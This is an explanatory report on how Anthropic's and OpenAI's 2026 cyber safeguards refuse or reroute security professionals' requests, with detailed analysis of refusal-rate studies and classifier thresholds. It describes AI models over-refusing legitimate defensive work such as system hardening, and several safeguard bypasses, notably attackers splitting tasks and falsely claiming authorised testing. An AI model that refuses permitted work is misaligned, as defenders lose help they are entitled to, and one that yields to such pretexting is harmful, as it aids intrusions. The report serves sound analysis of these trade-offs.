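# How security professionals experience AI cyber refusals, and whether refusals drive them away

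## Security work, AI safeguards and the question of churn

Companies that sell access to large AI models block or divert many requests about computer security. The same knowledge can help someone repair a system or break into it, and the text of a request rarely shows which the writer intends. Much of the burden falls on security professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both tightened their safeguards in 2026. This raised a commercial question as well as a safety one, since security professionals who keep running into refusals may put up with them or take their work to another model.

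An ordinary security task might begin when the maintainer of a free software library gets an email saying that a malformed image file can crash the library and let a stranger run code on the victim's machine. Some of these emails are wrong, so she wants to check the claim before she writes a patch and pushes thousands of users to install it. The surest way is to build the malformed file and see what happens. She gives an AI model the email and the source code, and asks for an input that triggers the flaw and a judgement of how much control it gives. An attacker with the same email would need the same file and could ask for it in the same words. Her request is therefore dual-use, meaning that the answer could help either a defender or an attacker.

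Maintainers probably have to check reported flaws more often than they used to. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda recalls telling new members of the Go programming language's security team that they owed a response to anyone who reported a flaw in confidence. According to a summary in the newsletter tl;dr sec, he argues that AI has changed that. Models now find flaws about as well as most security researchers do, anyone can run them, and the bottleneck is now working out which reported flaws are real. Large companies do the same checking. The internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare tried an Anthropic model on its own live code, and the model could write small demonstration attacks to test whether a flaw was exploitable, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Yet Anthropic's help page for security customers,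 *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives "validating exploits" as one of two examples of work that the company's safeguards may block.

The maintainer does security when she has to. Other people do it all day, and some of their jobs are closer to an attacker's than others. Incident responders work out what an intruder did inside a network and get the intruder out. Malware analysts take hostile programs apart to learn how they behave and how to detect them. Penetration testers break into a client's systems with the client's permission and report how they did it. Red teams also attack with permission, but they imitate a real adversary, often over weeks, to see whether the client's staff notice. Bug bounty hunters look for flaws in companies' products under published rules and are paid for each valid find. This report calls all of them defenders, a term it uses for anyone doing authorised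 security work, including attack testing. The vocabulary of their jobs may be enough to get them refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse defenders more often when a request contains an attacker's keywords.

A refusal is any response in which the system declines a request. It may come from the model itself, which was trained to decline some requests, or from a classifier, a separate automated filter that scores a conversation for signs of misuse and can stop or reroute it. In rerouting, usually called fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request, though perhaps not as the stronger model would have.

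A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request that its designers meant to allow. Other blocks look the same to the user but are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company had released that June, describes a "safety margin", in which Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls these blocks false positives too. The two kinds are worth distinguishing because better engineering can remove mistakes, while the width of the margin depends on how much risk the company decides to accept. A more accurate classifier would, however, make a narrow margin easier to defend.

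### Why the companies block security work

The companies' argument depends on what a model adds to an attacker's existing means. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that models of its class could give malicious actors help towards serious harm that they could not get from sources such as a search engine. It expected people who profit from cyberattacks to work hard to get around any protection, and concluded that the protection had to be broad. OpenAI acted as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that its February 2026 model could automate an attack from start to finish, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

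Some evidence of misuse already existed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model then surveyed the targets' networks, identified the most valuable databases, wrote exploit code, harvested passwords and extracted private data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also occasionally reported credentials that did not exist.

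The attackers got past the model's training by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. This is the most important detail for defenders, because real penetration testers would truthfully make the same claim. A model that accepts an honest statement of authorisation without checking it will also accept a false one, which seems the best reason the companies have for not simply taking users at their word.

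Later cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and whose AI agents rebuilt his malware whenever a security product detected it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a case closer to the maintainer's own work, in which Chinese undergraduates had Claude doing vulnerability research around the clock and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month. Request by request, much of that would be hard to tell from a diligent security team's work.

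Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its sister model Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly limit what the models can do for an attacker. The finding is only limited support for the safeguards, because the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two months of that period. A company can also report only the misuse it catches.

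### How the safeguards arrived in 2026

OpenAI moved first, releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, internal rules that forbid releasing a model with that rating until safeguards are in place. According to Goldman, the rating means OpenAI thought the model could enable real cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale. Paying customers could use it for everyday programming, but the company held back full access for automated use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, announced a pilot scheme with looser limits for users who verified their identity. It also conceded that a request such as "Find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from someone planning either to patch the code or to attack it, and that restrictions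 built around this ambiguity had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Under its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which started on 7 April, only a small group of organisations that secure critical software got access. A week later, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.7 on general sale, with new safeguards that automatically detect and block high-risk cyber requests. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber work than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with limiting those skills in training. The company said that experience with the safeguards would help it prepare for a broad release of stronger models. Professionals with legitimate reasons to do vulnerability research or penetration testing could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

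Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 broadly on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said that safeguards of any kind trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions, but this is an average over all users and a poor guide to how often a malware analyst triggers them. The company admitted that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* pointed out that Anthropic's own documentation called Opus 4.8 "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" at cyber tasks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described AI companies as gaining power because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

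On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, which is roughly what the maintainer wanted. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It described what the prompts had elicited as routine defensive work.

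Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the episode would "put people off relying on U.S. companies" and that Chinese suppliers would take the market. This is an informed prediction, and he gave no figures on what buyers did. OpenAI came under similar pressure when Washington asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

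The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Because the model was unavailable and then came back stricter, any moves away from it in the summer of 2026 are hard to interpret. A security team that moved its work in June may have done so because the model was gone rather than because it had refused requests, and one that moved in July could have been reacting to either.

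Since then, Anthropic has mostly widened access for people it can vet. On 21 August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it had put Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product, which returns findings and suggested patches but doesn't let users prompt the model directly. On 6 October, it relaunched the verification programme in three tiers, ranging from defensive work to testing critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that for everyone outside the programme, the safeguards on generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's help page, however, says that ordinary users can still review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts.

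### From a refusal to a lost customer

Evidence that safeguards refuse defenders' requests, or that defenders resent this, is easily mistaken for evidence that safeguards drive defenders away. A refusal appears in a log, but the defender may not notice it, may notice it without resenting it, or may resent it and stay.

Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, gives a first-hand example on his German IT-security blog. On 26 September, during a Claude Code session, he saw a message that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged the session and that Opus 4.8 was answering instead. He described the replacement as a weaker model and remarked that such a flag can be a false alarm. He applied for verification the same day and wrote a guide for readers who might want to do the same. His case shows that a user can trigger a safeguard and notice it without leaving,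 so a log of safeguard triggers can include people who remain customers. One blogger cannot show how common his reaction is.

Users can misjudge whether a safeguard has affected their work, even with a notice on the screen. They can blame a safeguard for an answer that was merely poor, or miss a block that happened deep inside an automated job. Perceived and actual effects therefore need separate measures, since either could be large while the other is small. Perceived degradation is how much worse users believe the service has become for their work. Measured capability loss is the drop in tasks completed, or in quality or speed, when safeguards are on compared with when they are off.

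Resentment is visible in public posts and interviews, but people who write angry posts often keep paying for the tool. Their employer may have chosen it, or the alternatives may refuse the same requests.

Churn means customers ending or sharply reducing their use of a service. Public evidence of churn among security users is thin, partly because customers can move work elsewhere without leaving. Many technical users use several providers at once, a practice called multihoming. Suppose a penetration tester keeps her Claude subscription for writing reports but moves her exploit work to an open-weight model, which she can download and run on her own machine without a company's classifier screening her requests. Anthropic would have lost the part of her work that the safeguards apply to, but its list of cancelled accounts would not show it.

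## How a security request is blocked, rerouted or answered

Suppose the library maintainer pastes the emailed bug report and the source code into Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in Anthropic's Fable line. She asks whether the flaw is real and requests a malformed image file that would trigger it. Anthropic has let every user search source code for vulnerabilities since Fable 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. But building the file is closer to writing an exploit, which the company intends to block. She may get an answer to only one part of her request, or to neither because she asked for both together.

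### How the companies sort security work

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
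| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The high-risk row is close to a list of offensive security jobs, and Anthropic accepts that professionals do this work routinely. It thinks legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. Even the prohibited row includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software during a red-team exercise. Anthropic blocks these because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

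Requests in the benign row may still go unanswered. Malware reverse engineering was in that row in July, but by October Anthropic was warning security customers that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has a similar scale with three steps: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. In February, OpenAI gave logged-in users the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, monitored them, and required those who frequently used it for high-risk dual-use work to verify their identity. A penetration tester therefore had access from the start, though she could lose it, whereas on Fable 5 she initially had no such access and Anthropic pointed her to the older Opus 4.8 and its verification programme.

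### The trained model and the filter around it

Both companies rely partly on the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer low-risk dual-use requests in full and to refuse help with harmful actions. For requests in between, it trained the model to give a "safe completion", the most useful answer possible without the high-risk detail. The user receives all of these responses as ordinary prose. She can recognise a refusal, but she may mistake a safe completion for a thin answer from a mediocre model.

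Fable's filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. First, a probe, a small detector, screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second language model, trained as a classifier, checks it. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The filter covers the model's output as well as the user's request, so it can stop an answer partway through.

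The split probably keeps computing costs down. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already produces, while having a second language model read every message would be slow and expensive. Most users' requests probably never reach the classifier.

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex also had two tiers, but the first one sorted by topic. A fast classifier, set to catch at least 90 per cent of cybersecurity content, passed what it caught to a reasoning model, which placed it on the three-step scale. Almost everything a defender does involves cybersecurity, so nearly all of their work would reach the second tier, while a web designer's requests rarely would.

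### What the user sees

If the filter stops the maintainer's request in the Claude app, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the app shows a notice and labels the reply with that model's name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless she changes it back. She can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and she chooses what to do next.

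Blocked security requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5, which receives blocked biology requests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse, in which case Anthropic suggests applying for verification. Anthropic also tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates, even though the models can help with routine security tasks.

Anthropic has had to reassure users that these notices are complete. When Fable 5 launched, the company did not tell people using the model for frontier AI development when a different safeguard, aimed at them, was active. Within days it apologised and made that safeguard visible. Its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, gave the cyber safeguards as an example of ones that users could already see. A security professional who had read about the hidden safeguard might still have wondered whether another one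 had caused a weak answer.

When a request is blocked, developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface that other programs use, instead receive a technically successful response, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One field marks the response as a refusal and another gives the category, here "cyber". The request goes to another model only if the developer has arranged for that. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

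The response includes a short explanation, whose wording varies. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". A sample for the same model from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the phrase "violative cyber content", which a defender is more likely to take as an accusation.

Anthropic doesn't charge API customers for a cyber request that it blocks before any output. It does charge for such blocked requests in three other categories, including biology, and says this is because it measures few false positives in them. False positives are presumably more common for cyber requests.

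For most customers, the error code "cyber_policy" from OpenAI's API means that OpenAI has suspended their access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which describes the arrangement in late 2026. Customers with zero data retention, whose traffic OpenAI doesn't keep, may also get the error for a single suspicious request. OpenAI applies these checks to models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, and uses different safeguards in Codex, its programming tool. Its February design for GPT-5.3-Codex included a fallback for some high-risk traffic.

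### Why a harmless follow-up can set off the filter

The maintainer gives up on the malformed file, switches back to Fable and asks for help wording the release notes. This request may also be rerouted to another model, because Fable reads the whole conversation each time it answers, and Anthropic's checks cover everything it reads, including the earlier request. The checks also cover files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. The bug report alone could trigger them, even though a stranger wrote it.

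On the API, her follow-up might not reach Fable. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, Anthropic records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests that allow fallback straight to that model. This avoids an attempt that the filter would predictably stop again.

In the 2025 espionage campaign, a filter that checked only the latest message would have scored only innocent-looking tasks, which is a good reason to judge conversations as a whole. The drawback is that a defender's alarming but legitimate material continues to count toward the score for the rest of the conversation.

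Agents, which carry out long jobs with little supervision, are more exposed to false alarms than people are. An agent testing a network might work through hundreds of files, logs and tool outputs, and each step could trigger a false alarm. If each step independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one in 100 steps would be about 39 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. Anthropic also weighted its classifiers' training data towards long-running agentic tasks, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

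Safeguards may flag a job only when it is well under way. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on 410 attempts to build exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of the attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Those flags were correct under Anthropic's rules, since the task was to write exploits. But an agent doing legitimate work would already have used up time and money if it were stopped at the same point.

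A person in a chat sees the notice and can explain what she is maintaining or ask a narrower question. This helps if the filter has misread her, but much less if she wants something that Anthropic blocks for everyone outside its verification programme. An unattended agent may stop. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Because a refusal counts as a successful response, monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it, and a team could find in the morning that its overnight scan had stopped before midnight. An agent that delegates work to subagents can run into several refusals in a single turn. The main agent's fallback setting doesn't apply to the subagents' calls, so the developer has to set one for each subagent.

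### Restrictions on a whole account

Users whose requests are repeatedly flagged can lose access to a model or their account, as well as individual answers. In February, OpenAI described a system of account strikes with expert review and penalties ranging from a warning to loss of advanced cyber capabilities, suspension or a ban. In late 2026, it may temporarily revoke API access to a model once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. The restriction lasts seven days, and customers who think it is a mistake and can't wait may appeal to support.

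If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI may cut off only the person concerned, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so one penetration tester at a consultancy could cause colleagues who have never asked about an exploit to lose access. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool", and said it expected its monitoring to flag some important and valuable uses.

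According to its published description, Anthropic acts mostly on individual requests, but it also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. In its verification programme, people review automated flags by default, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a user's access.

On Fable, a security professional may be interrupted every day but usually still gets an answer from a weaker model. On OpenAI's API, she may work undisturbed until she crosses the threshold, then lose the model for a week. The maintainer, who does this work occasionally, would probably prefer OpenAI's approach. A consultancy with deadlines might find a predictable fallback easier to plan around than a sudden lockout.

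### Where to set the threshold

A filter that scores requests also needs a cut-off, and Anthropic explained how it chose one in its account of redeploying Fable 5. The classifiers are meant to stop clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic also adds a safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests, so a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. For Fable 5 it made this margin "much larger than in any prior launch". It knew the extra blocks would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

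The margin also acts as a buffer when someone gets round the filter. Many such techniques are narrow, and Anthropic argues that a minor one unlocks only requests that were probably harmless. It classed the Amazon researchers' finding, which had led to the June export controls, as minor. The buffer may have limited the danger, but it didn't prevent the political consequences for the company, which give Anthropic a reason to keep the margin wide.

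An invented example, not based on any company's filter, shows why a wide margin is so burdensome for users. Suppose the filter gives each request a danger score. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The filter blocks every request that scores above a threshold, and widening the margin means lowering that threshold from 1.5 to 0.5.

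| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 69 (69%) | 93 (93%) |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 661 (7%) | 3,055 (31%) |
| False positives as a share of all blocks | 91% | 97% |

The lower threshold catches 24 more harmful requests and blocks about 2,400 more harmless ones, or roughly a hundred for each harmful one. False positives, which here include the deliberate margin blocks, as in Anthropic's usage, make up most of the blocks at either threshold because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Whether the company chose badly depends on how much damage those 24 requests could do, so a 97 per cent share of false positives doesn't show that it did.

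The average also understates how often defenders' harmless requests are blocked, because those requests look more like attacks than other people's do. If those requests scored 1 on average instead of 0, lowering the threshold would raise the share blocked from 31 to 69 per cent.

A more accurate filter could catch more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones. If harmful requests scored 3 on average instead of 2, the original threshold of 1.5 would catch 93 per cent of them and still block only 7 per cent of ordinary harmless requests. Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction. In September it kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. In biology, Anthropic had already redrawn the boundary in August so that many fewer harmless requests would trigger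 the classifier.

OpenAI has published measurements of this trade-off. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and ones that an earlier version had missed. Among user prompts, the monitor caught 78 per cent of those it should have flagged, and 37 per cent of its flags were correct. For the model's responses, the figures were 89 and 24 per cent. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as much as possible at the expense of precision. The results could be quite different on ordinary traffic. For defenders, though, the precision figures probably make the monitor look better than it is, because a flag counted as correct if the content was high-risk dual use, and authorised penetration testing often is.

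OpenAI listed this limited precision among its remaining safety risks because false alarms give reviewers more to check and can slow their search for real attackers. So even a company that cared only about stopping attacks would have some reason not to make the margin too wide.

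## How often legitimate security requests are refused

Published refusal rates run from under 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, mostly because the people measuring them count different things. Anthropic's 5 per cent covers every session on a model, while some outside testers looked only at security and biology questions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rate for security professionals alone. The closest substitute is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of ten models in use in 2026. The five strictest models refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the security requests that the researchers counted as safe.

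### Requests from a student competition

Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested models on 2,390 real requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams keep live systems running while professionals attack them. An earlier benchmark of false refusals in security, CyberSecEval 2, had used invented challenges. Each conversation was a single request and a single reply, so students could not explain or rephrase. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

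| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
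| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers counted flat refusals, polite deflections and generic answers that gave the student nothing to act on as refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post on the company's site, calls the 12.2 per cent "outright refusal" and adds that the rate rises once degraded answers are included, but according to the paper, the 12.2 per cent already includes them.

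Surprisingly, the models most often refused requests about system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings so that it is harder to break into, even though few tasks are more plainly defensive. It is also surprising that they refused students more often when the students mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. When a request contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, the models refused half the time. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

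### How far to trust the 12 per cent

Attack vocabulary explains much less of the refusals than the headline comparison suggests. The researchers searched for eleven words, and their percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them. The models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests with none of the words. The two groups also consist of different requests from different moments in the competition, although the paper describes them as semantically equivalent. Students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things.

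The researchers' own prediction test supports the same conclusion. They trained simple predictors to guess which requests the models had refused and scored them by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor using attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than guessing. One using embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Something in the content of a request therefore predicts refusal. The researchers think it is closeness in meaning to harmful material, but they haven't shown that, and they leave open what exactly the models are reacting to.

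The finding about authorisation is less reliable. By the same arithmetic, only about ten requests contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, so the 50 per cent rate probably means five refusals. The search for such claims was also loose, counting phrases like "our network" and the word "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus software. When the researchers removed the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. But the paper describes this as rewording the refused requests. If they reworded only those, the rate could hardly have gone up, and some requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any rewording. A fair test would also have sent the original requests again unchanged.

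The refusal rates by task have a similar problem because the paper doesn't report how many requests each category contained. The rate for system hardening could come from as few as sixteen requests, seven of them refused. Task category also barely predicted refusals (AUC 0.569), which suggests that the categories with high rates were small.

The 34.3 per cent refusal rate for malware analysis is probably too high. The researchers labelled replies as refusals automatically, by searching for set phrases. Most of the phrases were obvious, such as "I can't help", but the search also flagged any reply containing "potentially malicious", which a good explanation of a malware sample might well include.

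Three of the researchers checked the labels by reading 200 replies. They found refusals in 35 per cent of them, whereas the automatic search had flagged 50 per cent, and they concluded that their published rates are upper bounds. Reducing the overall rate of about 12 per cent in proportion would give about 8.5 per cent, but that correction may be wrong. The researchers describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but only about 12 per cent of a random sample should have been flagged. They may have deliberately drawn half of the sample from flagged replies.

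If so, the search made errors in both directions. It agreed with the researchers on 80 per cent of the replies, which implies that about 35 of the 100 replies it flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about 5 refusals among the 100 it did not flag. The full dataset had about 2,100 unflagged replies, so at that rate the search would have missed about 100 refusals. These would roughly cancel out the false alarms and leave the overall rate near 12 per cent. That estimate rests on only about five misses, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

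The researchers also said they would correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they never reported the result. The study therefore gives no evidence on whether refusals put the students at a disadvantage.

It seems safe to conclude that models in 2024 refused a noticeable minority of honest defensive requests, and that Claude did so more than Llama. The models' age is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in today's services. They came out before Anthropic and OpenAI put separate classifiers around their models, so the models themselves presumably made most of the refusals. In the 2026 test, by contrast, Saebo and colleagues traced 99.5 per cent of refusals by the companies' closed models to filters and fallbacks. Even if the 2024 refusal rates were measured perfectly, they would be little help in estimating how often those filters stop a defender.

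### What the companies' figures count

The best-known company figure, that the filter stopped requests in under 5 per cent of sessions, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post that launched Fable 5. A session counts once, whether the filter stopped one request or twenty. The figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity. It also includes blocks that Anthropic intended, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. The figure comes from early data, before Anthropic added the stricter classifier in July.

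Press reports give Anthropic's later figures as changes rather than rates. SecurityWeek covered the release of Opus 5, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered Fable 5.1, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered Fable 5.2.

| Model | Reported change | What Anthropic counted |
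|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | About 85% fewer than Fable 5 | Interventions, as an expectation at release |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer than Fable 5 | Cyber interventions per session, for some users |
| Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Cyber blocks in early testing in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork |

If both of the 60 per cent reductions held for the same person, someone who hit 100 cyber blocks on Fable 5 would hit about 16 on Fable 5.2. This is a rough guide at best, because the two figures use different units and the comparison for Fable 5.1 applies only to "some users". More importantly, Anthropic hasn't said how many blocks a typical defender started with. A penetration tester who went from ten blocks a day to fewer than two would probably be delighted, but 16 a day might still make the model unusable for penetration testing.

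Anthropic said that Opus 5's cyber safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, yet it expected about 85 per cent fewer interventions. If people ask similar things of both models, most of Fable 5's interventions probably involved either source-code searches, which Anthropic soon decided to allow, or requests that it wasn't really trying to stop, which were caught by the safety margin or by mistake. However, the 85 per cent figure was a forecast and may cover subjects other than security.

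For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tested its filters on real traffic. It sampled security-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. On a separate sample of vulnerability searches in source code, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 did about equally well.

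This is better evidence than a session average because it covers security work and tries to exclude requests that deserved a block. It probably still makes the filters look more accurate than they are. The Opus 4.7 and 4.8 sessions come from people who were able to work under those models' own safeguards, so the sample leaves out anyone who had given up. Restricting the test to purely defensive sessions also excludes mixed ones, such as when a library maintainer wants both a patch and a file that triggers the bug. One would expect the filter to have the most trouble with these mixed sessions.

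Fable 5.1 helps with a good deal of ordinary defensive work. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, found this by accident. In ten sessions, its testers split an exploit task into small defensive or educational requests, and the model helped with fixes, tests for those fixes and explanations of a type of flaw. The filter blocked the testers when they stated their real objective.

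### Outside tests of the 2026 models

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from several benchmark organisations that triggered Fable 5's safeguards in June while measuring other things. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35 per cent. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

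These organisations all counted test questions, and none set out to collect the questions defenders ask. Their results differ mainly because the tests contained different amounts of biology and security. Still, the Vals AI result makes it hard to believe that the 5 per cent average applied to people working in either field. That result doesn't separate the two fields, and Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back on most biology requests, so the rate for cybersecurity alone is uncertain.

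The test by Saebo and colleagues is much more relevant to the question because they tried to separate requests that a model should answer from those it should refuse. They started with 430 known flaws, most from real software and a few from hacking competitions, and turned each into three separate requests. In the first, they ask the model to find and explain a flaw in source code. In the second, they describe the flaw and ask for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as the maintainer's malformed image file. In the third, they ask for a working exploit.

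Some proofs of concept are much more dangerous than others. A file that crashes a program leaves an attacker with perhaps months of difficult work, while a command that runs on someone else's server is already an attack. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would leave an attacker less work. The researchers counted all 430 requests for analysis and the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

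Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning people can use them only through a company's service. Five of these refused every risky request, but also refused all 157 low-risk proofs of concept. The five were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Any of them would probably have refused to give the maintainer her file, even if it only crashed the library.

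GPT-6 Astra had the lowest refusal rate of the five on safe requests, at 28 per cent. Nearly all of its refusals were for proofs of concept, and it refused only 5 of the 430 requests for analysis. This looks more like a policy of explaining flaws but never demonstrating them than a faulty filter. The researchers think a model should write a harmless crash file, so they would consider those refusals false positives, but OpenAI may have meant to block such files.

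Opus 5.5's refusals are harder to justify. It refused 62 per cent of the safe requests, including about 209 of the 430 requests for analysis and every request for a proof of concept. Anthropic had said that Opus 5 permitted this kind of search through source code, and there is no obvious reason for its successor to be stricter. Part of the explanation may be that in 240 of the 430 tasks the model could also interact with a running copy of the vulnerable software. An agent probing a live service can look a lot like a penetration tester, whose work Anthropic does mean to block. But a human defender would often have a test copy running too.

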